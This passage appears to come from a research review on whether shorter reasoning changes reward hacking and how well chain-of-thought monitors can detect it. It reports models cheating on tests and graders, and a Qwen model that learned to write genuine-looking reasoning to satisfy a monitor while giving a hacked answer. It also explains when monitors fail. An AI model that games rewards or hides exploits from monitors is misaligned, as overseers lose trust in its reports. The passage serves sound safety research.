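More reasoning gives a model more chances to find an exploit, but it also makes the model more likely to succeed honestly. Tightening a limit can therefore increase or reduce cheating. In the Wordle games that Roth and colleagues built, models with fewer guesses tended to cheat more, but that limit did not apply to reading files. A token budget, by contrast, limits the reasoning behind both honest work and exploits.

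Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, looked for signs of reward hacking inside models at different reasoning lengths. They trained versions of three open models, with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. Each version was trained on a different mixture of ordinary and reward-hacking examples, with hacking examples making up between 0% and 100% of the mixture. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the internal activity of the version trained only on hacking examples from that of the version trained only on ordinary ones. The classifier estimates the probability that a model is hacking.

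Each version answered either directly or after reasoning for up to 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens. For Llama and Falcon, reasoning raised the estimated probability most in versions trained on 5% or 10% hacking examples. For Qwen, the estimate rose less or fell. Reasoning made little difference to versions trained on 50% or 90% hacking examples, whose estimates were already high, and none to those trained only on ordinary examples. Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that reasoning can amplify an existing tendency to hack but doesn't create one.

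These results measure internal activity, so they don't show that the models hacked more often. When the models answered directly, the classifier agreed fairly well with a language model that read their answers, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.96 for versions trained on any hacking examples. That check didn't cover answers that followed reasoning. The main comparison is between reasoning and no reasoning, so it provides little evidence about whether 512 tokens are more dangerous than 64.

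In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. Stopping a model partway might therefore cut off the most suspicious part of Qwen's reasoning but keep Llama's. Training models from either family to reason more briefly might not help, because the patterns were much the same at every length tested.

Counting unwanted actions at each effort setting would be more direct, but a single rate could mislead. Suppose a model is run 1,000 times at each of two settings. At low effort it solves 300 tasks honestly and cheats on 20, and at high effort it solves 800 honestly and cheats on 30. Cheating rises from 2% to 3% of all runs but falls from about 6% to 4% of the tasks that appear solved. An operator worried about rare disasters would care about the share of all runs, while one who relies on the results would care more about the share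 of apparent solutions.

Lower effort could prevent the worst exploits even if the total number stays the same. An agent that has time for only a few steps may be able to edit a test but not to break into another computer.

### What shorter reasoning reveals

People and monitoring programs read a model's chain of thought to find out whether it is cheating. If developers train the model to write less, the monitors have less to read. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out how much a monitor can gain from the reasoning in the best case. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought and Y whatever the monitor wants to detect, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They prove that reading Z can raise the accuracy of an ideal monitor by at most

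√(2 · I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information, in nats, which measures how much Z reveals about Y to someone who already knows the prompt. If it is 0.02 nats, reading the chain can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points, for example from 70% to 90%. If it is zero, the chain is no help at all.

The bound depends on the information in the chain of thought, not its length. A model could write 2,000 tokens of sound algebra without revealing that it will ignore the result and exploit the grader, while the six words "the grader accepts any negative number" would reveal the exploit. Deleting repeated checks from the algebra wouldn't make the exploit harder to detect, but deleting that sentence would leave the monitor with almost no evidence of it.

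A chain of thought can contain the reasoning a model needs for its task but lack the reasoning a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues show that the information a chain carries about the model's output is the sum of two parts, one about the property the monitor is looking for and one about everything else in the output. For example, a chain may reveal which algorithm a program will use without revealing whether the program also detects the test cases.

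For this reason, the more selective penalties may pose a risk of their own. Li and colleagues penalize reasoning steps unless they make the correct answer more likely. If a model came across a leaked answer, copying it into the reasoning would make the correct answer much more likely, so that step would escape most of the penalty. A remark that the answer looks leaked and that using it may not be allowed wouldn't make the correct answer more likely, so training could remove the remark. Li and colleagues didn't test such cases.

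Shorter reasoning might sometimes help a real monitor. Anwar and colleagues describe two ways a monitor can fall short of an ideal one. It may misinterpret what the reasoning implies about the model's output, or it may misjudge the output even when it has correct information about what the output will be. They cite cases of misjudgment in which misleading justifications distracted the monitor. A length penalty that removed such justifications could help the monitor, but one that pushed the model into private abbreviations would make misinterpretation more likely.

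*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* finds that models can be trained to reason more briefly without always making their reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor. The fixed penalty in the shopping system clearly did harm, leaving 99.8% of outputs with no reasoning to read. Both results can hold if the effect depends on what the penalty removes. Much of what a model writes after settling on an answer only repeats it, so a monitor loses little without that text compared with losing the explanation of how the model reached the answer.

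Reasoning can also become misleading without any length penalty. Anwar and colleagues trained a Qwen model on hard maths problems with a reward program that accepted any negative number. When they also rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor, it learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a hacked answer. In other experiments, the reasoning became harder to monitor even though the reward did not apply to it. They reduced the problem by adding a reward for reasoning that makes the model's final output more predictable. Developers could in principle combine such a reward with a length penalty, which would encourage the model to keep the informative parts when it shortens the rest.

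Commercial pressure may lead developers to remove written reasoning altogether. To make predictions fast enough on a shopper's phone, the RecGPT team designed a smaller model that does its intermediate work in internal states and writes only the predicted search, so there is no reasoning to read. The larger model that teaches it still writes out its reasoning, which the team can inspect during training.
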